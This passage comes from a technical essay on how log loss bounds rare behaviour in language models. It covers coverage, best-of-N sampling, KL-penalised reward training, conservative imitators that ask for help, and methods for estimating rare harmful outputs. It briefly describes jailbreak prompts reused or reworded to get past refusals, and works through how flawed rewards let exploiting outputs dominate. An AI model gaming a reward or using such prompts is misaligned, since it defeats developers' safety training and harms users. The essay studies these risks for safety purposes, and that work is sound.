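A smaller experiment shows how a single error can persist. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. Without interference, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one of the model's numbers in its history, around step 100, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct numbering within two steps. The model did get worse at recognising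 repeated records as the ledger went on. Its error rate on this task rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the later repeats were further from the originals.

Failures in more realistic tasks can be just as abrupt. In *Vending-Bench*, models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model falls into a loop in some runs and rarely gets out. These breakdowns show no clear link to the context window filling up. This pattern is closer to the model with a small chance of switching permanently to junk than to a gradual decline. Recovery has been improving, though. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that METR attributes the growing length of tasks models can complete mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

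### Training on the model's own rollouts

A developer can also train the model to drift less, rather than correct the drift during generation. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called energy-based fine-tuning. For each prefix from a real text, the model writes several short continuations. A frozen copy of the model converts these and the real continuation into lists of numbers, called features, which capture aspects of style and meaning. Training then rewards continuations that bring the average features of the model's text closer to those of the real text. This method matches thousands of statistics of the rollouts, where Braverman and colleagues match one, and it doesn't need a grader to judge which outputs are good.

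They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on log loss and with reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing its tests. The table shows the best results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on programming questions with solutions.

| Training | Log loss, nats per token | Feature mismatch | Solved in one greedy attempt | Solved in at least one of 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
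| None (base model) | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Log loss | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5% | 75.2% |
| Energy-based | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8% | 77.1% |

Reinforcement learning solved more problems but more than doubled the log loss. Energy-based training improved both, and it reached a lower log loss than ordinary fine-tuning, which trains on log loss directly. This held even when the researchers left log loss out of the energy-based training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning must therefore have stopped well short of the lowest log loss this network could reach.

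The advantage in log loss nearly disappeared on raw code without questions, at 0.499 against 0.501, although the energy-based model still solved more problems. The training continuations were only 8 tokens long, yet the better match in features persisted in much longer outputs. Jelassi and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each training step is slower than in ordinary fine-tuning because the model has to generate text, so they recommend using the method after training on log loss.

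## What the loss says about rare events and rare prompts

A small D gives little protection against rare harmful behaviour. A model that writes well almost all the time may still do something harmful once in a million rollouts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million occurs about 2,500 times a day.

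### Events that never happen in the source

If the source never produces an event E, the coin bound, kl(P(E), Q(E)) ≤ D, reduces to −ln(1 − Q(E)) ≤ D. The model can therefore produce E with a probability of at most

Q(E) ≤ 1 − e^(−D).

For small D this is close to D. With D = 0.01 the limit is 1.0%, much tighter than the 7.1% from Pinsker's inequality.

D alone cannot guarantee a tighter limit than this, because a mixture like the one that writes junk 99% of the time reaches it. The model draws from the source with probability e^(−D) and produces an instance of E the rest of the time, which adds exactly D nats of loss per text. With D = 0.01, about one rollout in 100 is an instance of E.

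Guaranteeing that E happens at most once in a billion rollouts would require D to be at most a billionth of a nat. Nobody could check this by measuring the loss, even if they knew the entropy of the source exactly. If the loss on individual texts has a standard deviation of 10 nats, estimating the average loss to within a billionth of a nat takes about 10²⁰ texts.

The mixture is artificial, but a sensible learner also gives some probability to things it has never seen. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an imitator that learns by Bayes' rule can't know which actions the demonstrator would refuse to take in an unfamiliar situation. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard Bayesian estimate, gives a probability of 1/1,002 to an action that never appeared in 1,000 demonstrations of the same situation. With no demonstrations, it gives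 1/2. Training keeps the divergence from demonstrator to imitator small, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite if the imitator gives any probability to an action the demonstrator never takes.

### Events that are rare in the source

A model can also leave out something that the source does. Suppose one source text in a million warns about a particular drug interaction, while only one rollout in a trillion does. The excess loss from this is

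10⁻⁶ × ln(10⁻⁶/10⁻¹²) − 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.000013 nats per sequence.

The subtracted term accounts for the slightly higher probability that all other texts get when the model drops the warning. The loss has barely changed, even though the warning has practically disappeared. Even if the model gave the warning a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the loss would rise by only 0.0002 nats.

The table applies the coin bound with D = 0.01 to events of different frequencies.

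| Frequency in source texts | Lowest possible in rollouts | Highest possible in rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.3% | 14.8% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 60 million | 1.4% |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹ | 1.0% |
| never | 0 | 1.0% |

The bound is informative for events whose frequency is above D and nearly useless for much rarer ones. It guarantees that an event of frequency p is at least half as common in rollouts as in the source only if D is below about 0.19p. For the drug warning, that threshold is 0.0000002 nats.

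### How trained models misjudge rare sentences

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, found both kinds of error in an experiment with an artificial language. They trained a version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and used its output as the source, so they could compute the true probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on samples from this source and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones. Almost any sentence is rare under this source, and even "so what's going to happen?" had a probability of about one in 36 million.

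The new models gave unseen sentences from the source too little probability on average. This was bound to happen, because the average shortfall in log-probability is D. The shortfall was larger for rarer sentences, which is more informative. Length may explain part of the difference, since long sentences tend to be rarer and each token adds error. Training on 30 million sentences instead of one million reduced the shortfall, but the improvement levelled off.

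LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by making up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, such as swapping or deleting tokens. The model gave too much probability to the heavily edited sentences but did not overestimate the most common sentences. This fits Zucchet and Linderman's claim that models assign some probability outside the range of real data. LeBrun and colleagues tested only GPT-2 models and an older recurrent network, so the effect may be much smaller in current models.

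### Rare prompts

D is an average over source texts, so it can hide very bad behaviour on a small set of prompts. By the chain rule, one can split D into the excess loss on the prompt and the average excess loss on the continuation. A set of prompts with frequency δ contributes δ times its own average excess to this total. No other part of the total can be negative, so

average excess on the set ≤ D/δ.

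With D = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, the limit is 100 nats. If every source continuation has some property, the coin bound then guarantees only that at least a fraction e^(−100), or about 10⁻⁴³, of the model's continuations have it too. That fraction is so small that the model could answer every one of these prompts with junk.

By the same inequality, the excess is above x nats for at most a fraction D/x of prompts, so with D = 0.01 it is above 0.5 nats for at most 2% of them. But that is 2% of the prompts in the source, which may differ from the prompts users choose. If a company deploys a model to answer questions about a product that hardly appears in the training text, nearly all of its users' prompts will be rare in the source.

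Some users also look for bad prompts on purpose. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. An attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly, however rare it was in the training data. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) give such shifts in the distribution of inputs as one reason to care about behaviour that never arises in training.

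### Why the ratio of probabilities matters

A small D means that typical source texts aren't much less likely under the model than under the source. It doesn't limit the factor by which the model can make an event more likely. In the mixture above, E is impossible under the source and has a probability of 1% under the model, an infinite relative increase, but D is only 0.01 nats.

This matters most when the rarest events do the most damage. Suppose the source text's writers took more care to avoid more damaging events, so that an event that does 100 units of damage has a probability of 1%, and one that does a billion units has a probability of one in a billion. The expected damage from each is 1 unit per text. If the model raises the first event's probability from 1% to 2%, its expected damage rises to 2 units, and D is at least 0.003 nats. If the model raises the second event's probability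 from one in a billion to 1%, its expected damage rises to 10 million units, but D can be as low as 0.010 nats.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) uses the same two changes in probability to argue for a different kind of guarantee. People generally keep the probability of devastating events well below 1%, so if a demonstrator almost never does something, there may be a very good reason. If the model made every event at most C times as likely as the source does, its expected damage would be at most C times the source's, however bad the worst event was. But a low log loss doesn't guarantee that any such C exists.

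### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that comes closer to this guarantee. It acts in a single run that never restarts, and it can ask the demonstrator to choose an action at any step. At each step it does the following:

1. It holds a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule from the actions the demonstrator has chosen so far.
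2. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every candidate above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

For example, suppose two candidate models of a driver remain. One gives braking a probability of 0.7, steering 0.3 and accelerating 0. The other gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.3 and asks the driver with probability 0.2. It never accelerates on its own, because one candidate gives accelerating a probability of 0.

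If the true model of the demonstrator is among the kept candidates, the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action is at most the demonstrator's own probability, π. If the probability of asking the demonstrator is θ, the action's total probability is at most π + θπ, or (1 + θ) times its probability with the demonstrator in control. So an action that the demonstrator never takes has probability zero.

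Over a run of t steps, the factors of (1 + θ) multiply to at most e^(Σθ). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that θ shrinks over time, in the sense that the expected sum of θ³ over an infinite run is at most

s = A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of actions and w is the weight that the true model had at the start. The sum of θ itself can still grow without limit, so the ratio can too, but only slowly.

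Their main theorem on safety is that unlikely events stay unlikely. If a bad event has a very small probability p under the demonstrator, the probability that it happens under the imitator within t steps is at most roughly

t²s / (ln(1/p))³.

A rough argument explains the form of this bound. For the event to become reasonably likely, Σθ has to reach about ln(1/p). Over t steps, Σθ³ must then be at least (ln(1/p))³/t². The expected value of Σθ³ is at most s, so Markov's inequality gives a bound of this form.

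The bound applies to runs in which the true model is always among the kept candidates. The chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w, so α has to be far below w, which is hard to ensure because nobody knows w in advance. The theorem also assumes that the true model starts among the candidates, and that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts differently depending on who chose an action.

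The bound shrinks very slowly as the event becomes rarer. If the event's probability under the demonstrator falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, ln(1/p) doubles and the bound falls by a factor of eight. The constant s is also very large because of the α⁻³ term.

In a toy experiment, the imitator did far better than the theory guarantees. It had to choose restaurant features for a travel agency with three clients, who each cared about four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star. Each candidate model gave each of the 12 features a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 531,441 candidates. A client would quit if the recommendations fitted some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, no client quit. The imitator asked the demonstrator about 487 times per run,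 or in about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps when a client wanted a recommendation. If every candidate starts with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theory puts no limit on the number of questions in a run of this length.

Later work on asking for help shows why some assumption about the demonstrator is necessary. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score a learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm that does almost as well as the mentor and asks less and less often, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this with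 a rule that lets the learner act on its own only in states close to ones it has already asked about.

None of this applies directly to pretraining, because a fixed corpus can't supply answers to new questions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also note that computing the conservative imitator exactly is intractable, so nobody has yet been able to test it as the basis for a language model.

### Measuring rare outputs by sampling

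A developer can estimate how often a model does something harmful by drawing rollouts and counting the harmful ones. This estimates Q(E) directly and requires no knowledge of the source. If n independent rollouts contain no harmful output, the true rate is probably below 3/n, because an event with probability q is absent from all n rollouts with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−nq), which is about 5% when q = 3/n. So 10,000 clean rollouts are consistent with a rate of 0.03%, which would be 750,000 of ChatGPT's daily messages. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion clean rollouts. As Wu and Hilton note, you can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰ from a count of zero.

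Most safety tests draw only one or a few answers per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested models trained to refuse harmful requests, drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, but with 10,000 samples it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

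Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and with so many answers per request, even rare mistakes could affect the results. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if the model under test never gave a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 answers. If it was as accurate on the other models, false alarms explain only a small part of Llama's 74%.

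Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They make harmful answers more common by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, draw answers from this altered model, and weight each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and altered models. If harmful answers have a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the altered one, 500 samples contain about 100 harmful answers. Their average weight is about 0.0005, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. However, if the altered model rarely writes some kinds of harmful answer that the original writes, most sets of samples will miss them and the estimate will usually be too low.

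Liu and colleagues instead sample from the original model and use more of the computation on beginnings that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Suppose 1,000 partly written stories each have a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them seem to be turning toxic. The algorithm resamples those 10 into 500 copies with a weight of 0.00002 each, and the other 990 into 500 with a weight of 0.00198 each. The model then continues all 1,000. Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is correct on average even if the algorithm guesses poorly which stories will turn toxic.

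They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, about a million direct samples gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for a toxic story. One version of the new method averaged 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs of 14,336 samples. The close match is partly luck, since the million samples contained only about 13 toxic stories, and a count that small has a standard error of 28%. Estimates from individual runs also varied by more than the probability itself. This version was twice as efficient as direct sampling on this prompt. But direct sampling with the same number of samples would have found no toxic stories in 84% of runs, compared with 6% for this version.

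The new method is also useful when someone changes the definition of harm after sampling. In a test with a different prompt, Liu and colleagues loosened their toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. Versions guided by the model's internal activations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference, while their implementation of Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low because its samples were concentrated on the old definition.

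In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted a technique from statistical physics to look for unusually hard-to-read children's stories. They cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that favours hard-to-read text. They repeated this many times with different strengths of the rule, then combined the samples and corrected for the rule's bias.

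### Rare inputs

A model can also be dangerous because a few inputs reliably trigger bad behaviour. Wu and Hilton studied this with greedy decoding, where each input has a fixed output, and estimated how often random inputs would make a small model output a particular token. They measured token probabilities with 4.3 billion samples, chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

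Wu and Hilton's best methods were forms of importance sampling that search for inputs that trigger the token. They also tried methods that avoid this search. One splits the model's final activations into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines each first part with each second part, turning 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It did worse than importance sampling, but they think avoiding search is worth pursuing because search sometimes fails completely. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

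In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran these methods on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, the search-based methods often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The method that assumes independence avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Their method breaks a rare event into stages. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six stages with a probability of 1/10 each. The method samples from a distribution fitted to the model's activations, so its accuracy depends on how well that distribution fits.

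Parulekar and Liu's method was less biased than the one that assumes independence, but its errors varied more from token to token. It scored better when over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, and worse when underestimates were penalized much more. The heavier penalty on underestimates seems more appropriate for a safety test, because an overestimate leads to unnecessary work and an underestimate can lead to an unsafe release.

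### Forecasting from a small set of prompts

In deployment, both the prompts and the outputs vary. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad output, then extrapolated to the worst prompt in a much larger set. They found that −ln of the worst prompt's probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. −ln of the probability then falls from 18.4 to 13.8, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 prompts, would reduce it to 7.8, so the forecast probability for the worst prompt is about 0.0004.

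They tested this on prompts that asked several Claude models about dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, rather than of any harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast this probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the ten worst, were too low 72% of the time.

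The total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a test set with only one wording of each request may miss the wordings most likely to produce harm. An attacker who keeps rewording a request until something works is also sampling from a different distribution, which the forecasts don't cover.

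## What changes when samples are selected or rewarded

A small D guarantees least about rare outputs, and selecting or rewarding samples makes rare outputs common if they score highly. A behaviour that appears in one sample in 10,000 barely affects someone who draws a single sample, but it matters a great deal if they draw 10,000 and keep the one with the highest score, or train the model to score highly.

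### Choosing the best of N samples

In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N answers to a prompt, scores each with a reward function and returns the highest-scoring one. If 1% of a model's answers are correct and correct answers always score higher than incorrect ones, best-of-100 returns a correct answer 63% of the time and best-of-500 does so 99.3% of the time.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the best-of-N output. Let F(y) be the probability that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y if all N samples score no higher than y but not all score strictly lower, which has probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

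The same formula applies when the reward function is flawed. Suppose 1% of answers are correct, and another 0.1% are wrong but score higher than the correct ones.

| Samples drawn, N | Result is correct | Result exploits the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 57% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

Accuracy peaks at about 72%, near 240 samples, and then falls sharply. The damage can grow only gradually with N, because best-of-N makes an event at most N times as likely as in a single sample.

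Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the best-of-N distribution to the original model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.6 nats for N = 100. Earlier papers treated this bound as the exact divergence, but with only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Log loss measures divergence in the opposite direction, for which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of N − 1 − ln N, or 94 nats for N = 100. So even if a base model matched its source perfectly, its selected outputs could be very far from the source.

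### The coverage profile

Whether best-of-N can find good answers depends on how badly the model underrates them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile:

Cov(N) = the probability that P(y)/Q(y) ≥ N, for a text y drawn from the source.

This is the share of source texts to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability, so lower values are better.

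The condition is the same as ln(P/Q) ≥ ln N, so the coverage profile describes the upper tail of ln(P/Q), whose mean over source texts is D. For the drink orders, ln(P/Q) is 0.154 for tea (70% of orders), 0.300 for hot coffee (27%) and −1.897 for iced coffee (3%). The mean is 0.132, as before. Cov(1.2) is 27%, and Cov(2) is zero because the model gives every order more than half its true probability.

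A small mean limits the tail. Chen and colleagues use the bound

Cov(N) ≤ D / (ln N − 1 + 1/N),

which they simplify to D / ln(N/e). To prove it, write r for P/Q. Then D is the average under Q of r ln r − r + 1, because r itself averages to 1 under Q. This expression is never negative, so leaving out some texts can only lower the total. For texts with r ≥ N, dividing the expression by r gives ln r − 1 + 1/r, which is at least ln N − 1 + 1/N. These texts make up a share Cov(N) of the source, so they alone contribute at least Cov(N) × (ln N − 1 + 1/N) to D.

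The bound is nearly exact in some cases. For example, if an event has a probability of 10% under the source and 0.01% under the model, and the two agree otherwise, then D is 0.596 nats. The bound on Cov(1,000) is 10.1%, and the true value is 10%.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose the source answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and Cov(100) for this question is 10%. Then at least 60% of the source's probability is on correct answers that the model gives more than 1/100 of the probability the source gives them. The model therefore gives these answers a total probability of at least 0.6%, so 500 samples contain at least one of them about 95% of the time.

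Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if Cov(M) is at most one half, best-of-N with N = 2M ln(1/ε) samples achieves an average reward within Cov(M) + ε of the source's, for any reward between 0 and 1. They also prove that coverage is necessary. For any model and any N of at least 2, there is a reward function for which best-of-N's average reward is lower than the source's by at least half of Cov(2N). This function rewards only the texts that are at least 2N times as likely under the source as under the model. The source produces one of these texts with probability Cov(2N), while N samples from the model contain one with at most half that probability.

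Combining this result with the bound from D gives roughly e^(D/ε) samples for a shortfall of ε. With D = 1 nat, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.11 takes about 550,000 samples. With D = 10 nats, it takes about 7 × 10⁴⁴. Since D usually grows in proportion to length, the required number of samples would grow exponentially with length. These figures assume the worst case, in which the tail is as heavy as D allows. Training on log loss often produces a much lighter tail.

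### A coin with an infinite expected divergence

Chen and colleagues' simplest example is a coin that rarely lands heads. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.1%, and a learner estimates it as the frequency of heads in 1,000 tosses. There is a 37% chance that no toss lands heads, in which case the learner gives heads a probability of zero and D is infinite. The expected D is infinite for any number of tosses, because there is always some chance that none lands heads.

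Coverage is still good, though, because a learner that has never seen heads fails to cover only the 0.1% of outcomes that are heads, so Cov(N) is 0.1% for every N above 1. If heads had a probability of 1% instead, the learner would give it more than half its true probability about 93% of the time, in which case Cov(2) is zero. In general, either heads is common enough for the learner to estimate it reasonably well, or it is so rare that missing it reduces coverage only slightly. After n tosses, Cov(2) is at most about ln(1/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ.

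### Lower loss with worse coverage

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, where they knew the source exactly. Each graph had eight layers of four nodes between a start and a target. Two layers had two nodes that led onwards and the rest had one, so there were four valid paths. In 90% of graphs the correct path followed one rule at the two choices, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The prompt revealed which rule applied, but only through a calculation too hard for the model to learn.

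D fell throughout fine-tuning. Coverage improved until around the middle of training, then got worse. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model has learned both rules but has no information about which one applies, so it can vary only how it splits its probability between them.

| Probability of common and rare rule | D, nats | Cov(4) | Correct in one sample | Correct in at least one of 8 |
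| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.325 | 10% | 82% | 95.7% |

The second model has lower log loss and is better for someone who draws one sample, but the first is better for someone who draws eight. In the experiment, D and coverage predicted success about equally well for small numbers of samples, but coverage was the better predictor for larger numbers.

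A second experiment varied the length, with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. Of the graphs, 94% had only one valid path, and another 5% had two options at half of the layers and a rule that the model failed to learn. By the end of training, D had grown in proportion to the number of layers, while Cov(16) was about the same at every length. If the model gives both options equal probability at each choice, this 5% of graphs adds 0.14 nats to D with 8 layers and 0.42 nats with 24. It adds 5 percentage points to Cov(16) in both cases, because each graph that the model fails to cover counts only once, regardless of its length.

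### Why coverage can improve faster than log loss

Chen and colleagues' main theorem explains this pattern. Its assumptions are those of the Hellinger theorem that Rohatgi and colleagues restate: n independent training texts, a model class that contains the source, and training that finds the lowest log loss. Then for any N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, Cov(N) is at most a constant times

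(fine term) / ln N + (coarse term).

The fine term is about ln(M₁)/n, where M₁ is the number of models in the class that are distinguishable at high resolution. The coarse term is (ln M₂ + ln(1/δ))/n, where M₂ is the number of models that differ by a large factor, some small power of N, on at least one text. Neither term depends explicitly on text length, although longer texts can make a class richer. The Hellinger theorem already implied a length-independent bound on coverage. The new result adds that coverage improves as N grows, because the fine term is divided by ln N and M₂ shrinks.

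The proof compares a model's likelihood on the training data with the source's. Suppose a model gives 10% of source texts less than a hundredth of their true probability. About 100 of every 1,000 training texts will be of this kind, and each lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, relative to the source. To be selected, the model has to make up at least about 460 nats by chance on the other 900 texts. The amount it can gain by chance is limited, and the limit depends on how many models are being compared. Log loss therefore penalises poor coverage directly. The proof doesn't need an upper limit on the loss from any one text, whereas bounds on D do, and that limit makes them depend on text length.

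D can grow faster with text length H than the bound on coverage does. Chen and colleagues construct a one-parameter class in which, whatever method picks the model, some source makes D at least H/(4n) with probability at least 25%. For n = 1,000 texts of H = 10,000 tokens each, that is 2.5 nats. In classes of this type, the bound on coverage depends on H only through a logarithm.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. Real training doesn't find the likeliest model. Chen and colleagues prove that one pass of plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each text or small batch, can give coverage that worsens in proportion to text length. Rescaling each update by its size removes this dependence on length, and they speculate that Adam, the usual training method for language models, has a similar benefit. If the class doesn't contain the source, maximum likelihood can select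 a model with worse coverage even when another model in the class covers everything. The theorem's constants are also unspecified, so it can't be used to certify a particular model.

Cov(N) and D both depend on the source's unknown probabilities, but developers can compare candidate models with each other. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares each candidate with every rival, counting the held-out texts to which the rival assigns at least N times the candidate's probability. The winner is the candidate whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the first graph experiment, this method selected better models for repeated sampling than choosing the lowest D did.

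### Coverage before and during reward training

Reinforcement learning depends on coverage much as best-of-N does. If none of a model's sampled answers to a prompt earns a reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether better coverage at the start helps. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo-3 7B on mathematics and code, but at each step skipped the examples whose loss had fallen the most since fine-tuning began, so more of the training went to answers to which the model still gave too little probability. The share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in 15 of 18 settings, by up to 17 percentage points. Results for a single attempt were mixed.

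Both versions then went through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Afterwards, the version with filtered fine-tuning had higher single-attempt accuracy in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In one comparison, on programming problems, its accuracy before reinforcement learning was 51.4%, against 53.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, so a developer choosing a starting point by single-attempt accuracy would have picked ordinary fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the filtered version reached 73.5% and the ordinary version 69.6%.

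Reward training can also reduce coverage. Suppose a model gives the best answer, with a reward of 1, 20% of the time and a decent answer, with a reward of 0.9, 60% of the time. The other 20% is spread over a thousand useless answers. Plain gradient ascent on the average reward raises an answer's probability faster if the answer is already common, so at first the decent answer gains probability while the best one loses it. By my calculation, the best answer falls to about 11% before it recovers, while the average reward rises throughout.

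*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient ascent can make optimal answers so rare that training needs exponentially many steps to recover, even with exact gradients. This happens in an example where the base model needs at most six samples on average to find an optimal answer, so best-of-N fails with a probability of at most 6/N. A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal model is also too weak to stop it. Periodically replacing the base model in the penalty with the latest trained model helps, because each round can then use a strong penalty.

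Measurements on real models are mixed. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) finds that post-training tends to make success all-or-nothing on each task. The largest models tested lost coverage, and their base models often solved more tasks when given enough samples. Models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gained coverage, mainly because post-training taught them basic skills such as writing well-formed tool calls. The results of best-of-N depend on the upper tail of the rewards instead of their average, so a developer who plans to use it could train for it directly, as *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) proposes.

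### Rewards with a KL penalty

Developers often train on a reward minus a penalty, β × KL(π‖Q), where π is the new model and Q the base model. They hope that a model close to one that imitates people will not behave in ways people wouldn't. The best possible trade-off, which Beirami and colleagues restate, is to multiply the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward and rescale:

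π(y) ∝ Q(y) × e^(reward(y)/β).

The new probabilities no longer estimate how often the source would produce a text, so the model may also lose its calibration.

Small changes in β can have large effects. Suppose one output in a million exploits a flaw and gets a reward of 1, while all others get 0.5. The exploit makes up 2.2% of the new model's outputs when β = 0.05 and 95% when β = 0.03.

A KL limit also constrains rare events much less than best-of-N does. Best-of-100 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000, and its KL divergence is at most 3.6 nats. But another policy with a divergence of 3.6 nats can produce the event 31% of the time, and a limit of 10 nats allows 76%.

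### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

Even a tight limit only keeps the new model close to the base model, which is itself an approximation. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances guarantees that if A and C are both near B, they are near each other. The new model can therefore be close to the base model and still be far from what the base model closely approximates.

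The proof needs only two coins. The demonstrator's coin never lands heads. The base model and the reward-trained model both use a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. The divergence from the demonstrator to the base model, which pretraining keeps small, is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. The divergence from the trained model to the base model is zero. But the divergence from the trained model to the demonstrator is infinite, because the trained model sometimes produces heads and the demonstrator never does. The result is the same for any smaller positive probability of heads.

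In this example, the trained model still behaves almost exactly like the demonstrator. Total variation distance does obey the triangle inequality, so if both divergences are tiny, the probability of any event can change only slightly. The practical danger comes from combining a small error with a larger KL limit. If D is 0.01 nats, the base model can give a forbidden action a probability of up to 1%. A trained model within 1 nat of the base model can take that action 36% of the time, and one within 4.6 nats can always take it.

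Limiting total variation distance would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising policy under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise reward, even if the base model copies the demonstrator perfectly. A KL limit at least guarantees that anything impossible under the base model stays impossible.

### The theorem about unprecedented events

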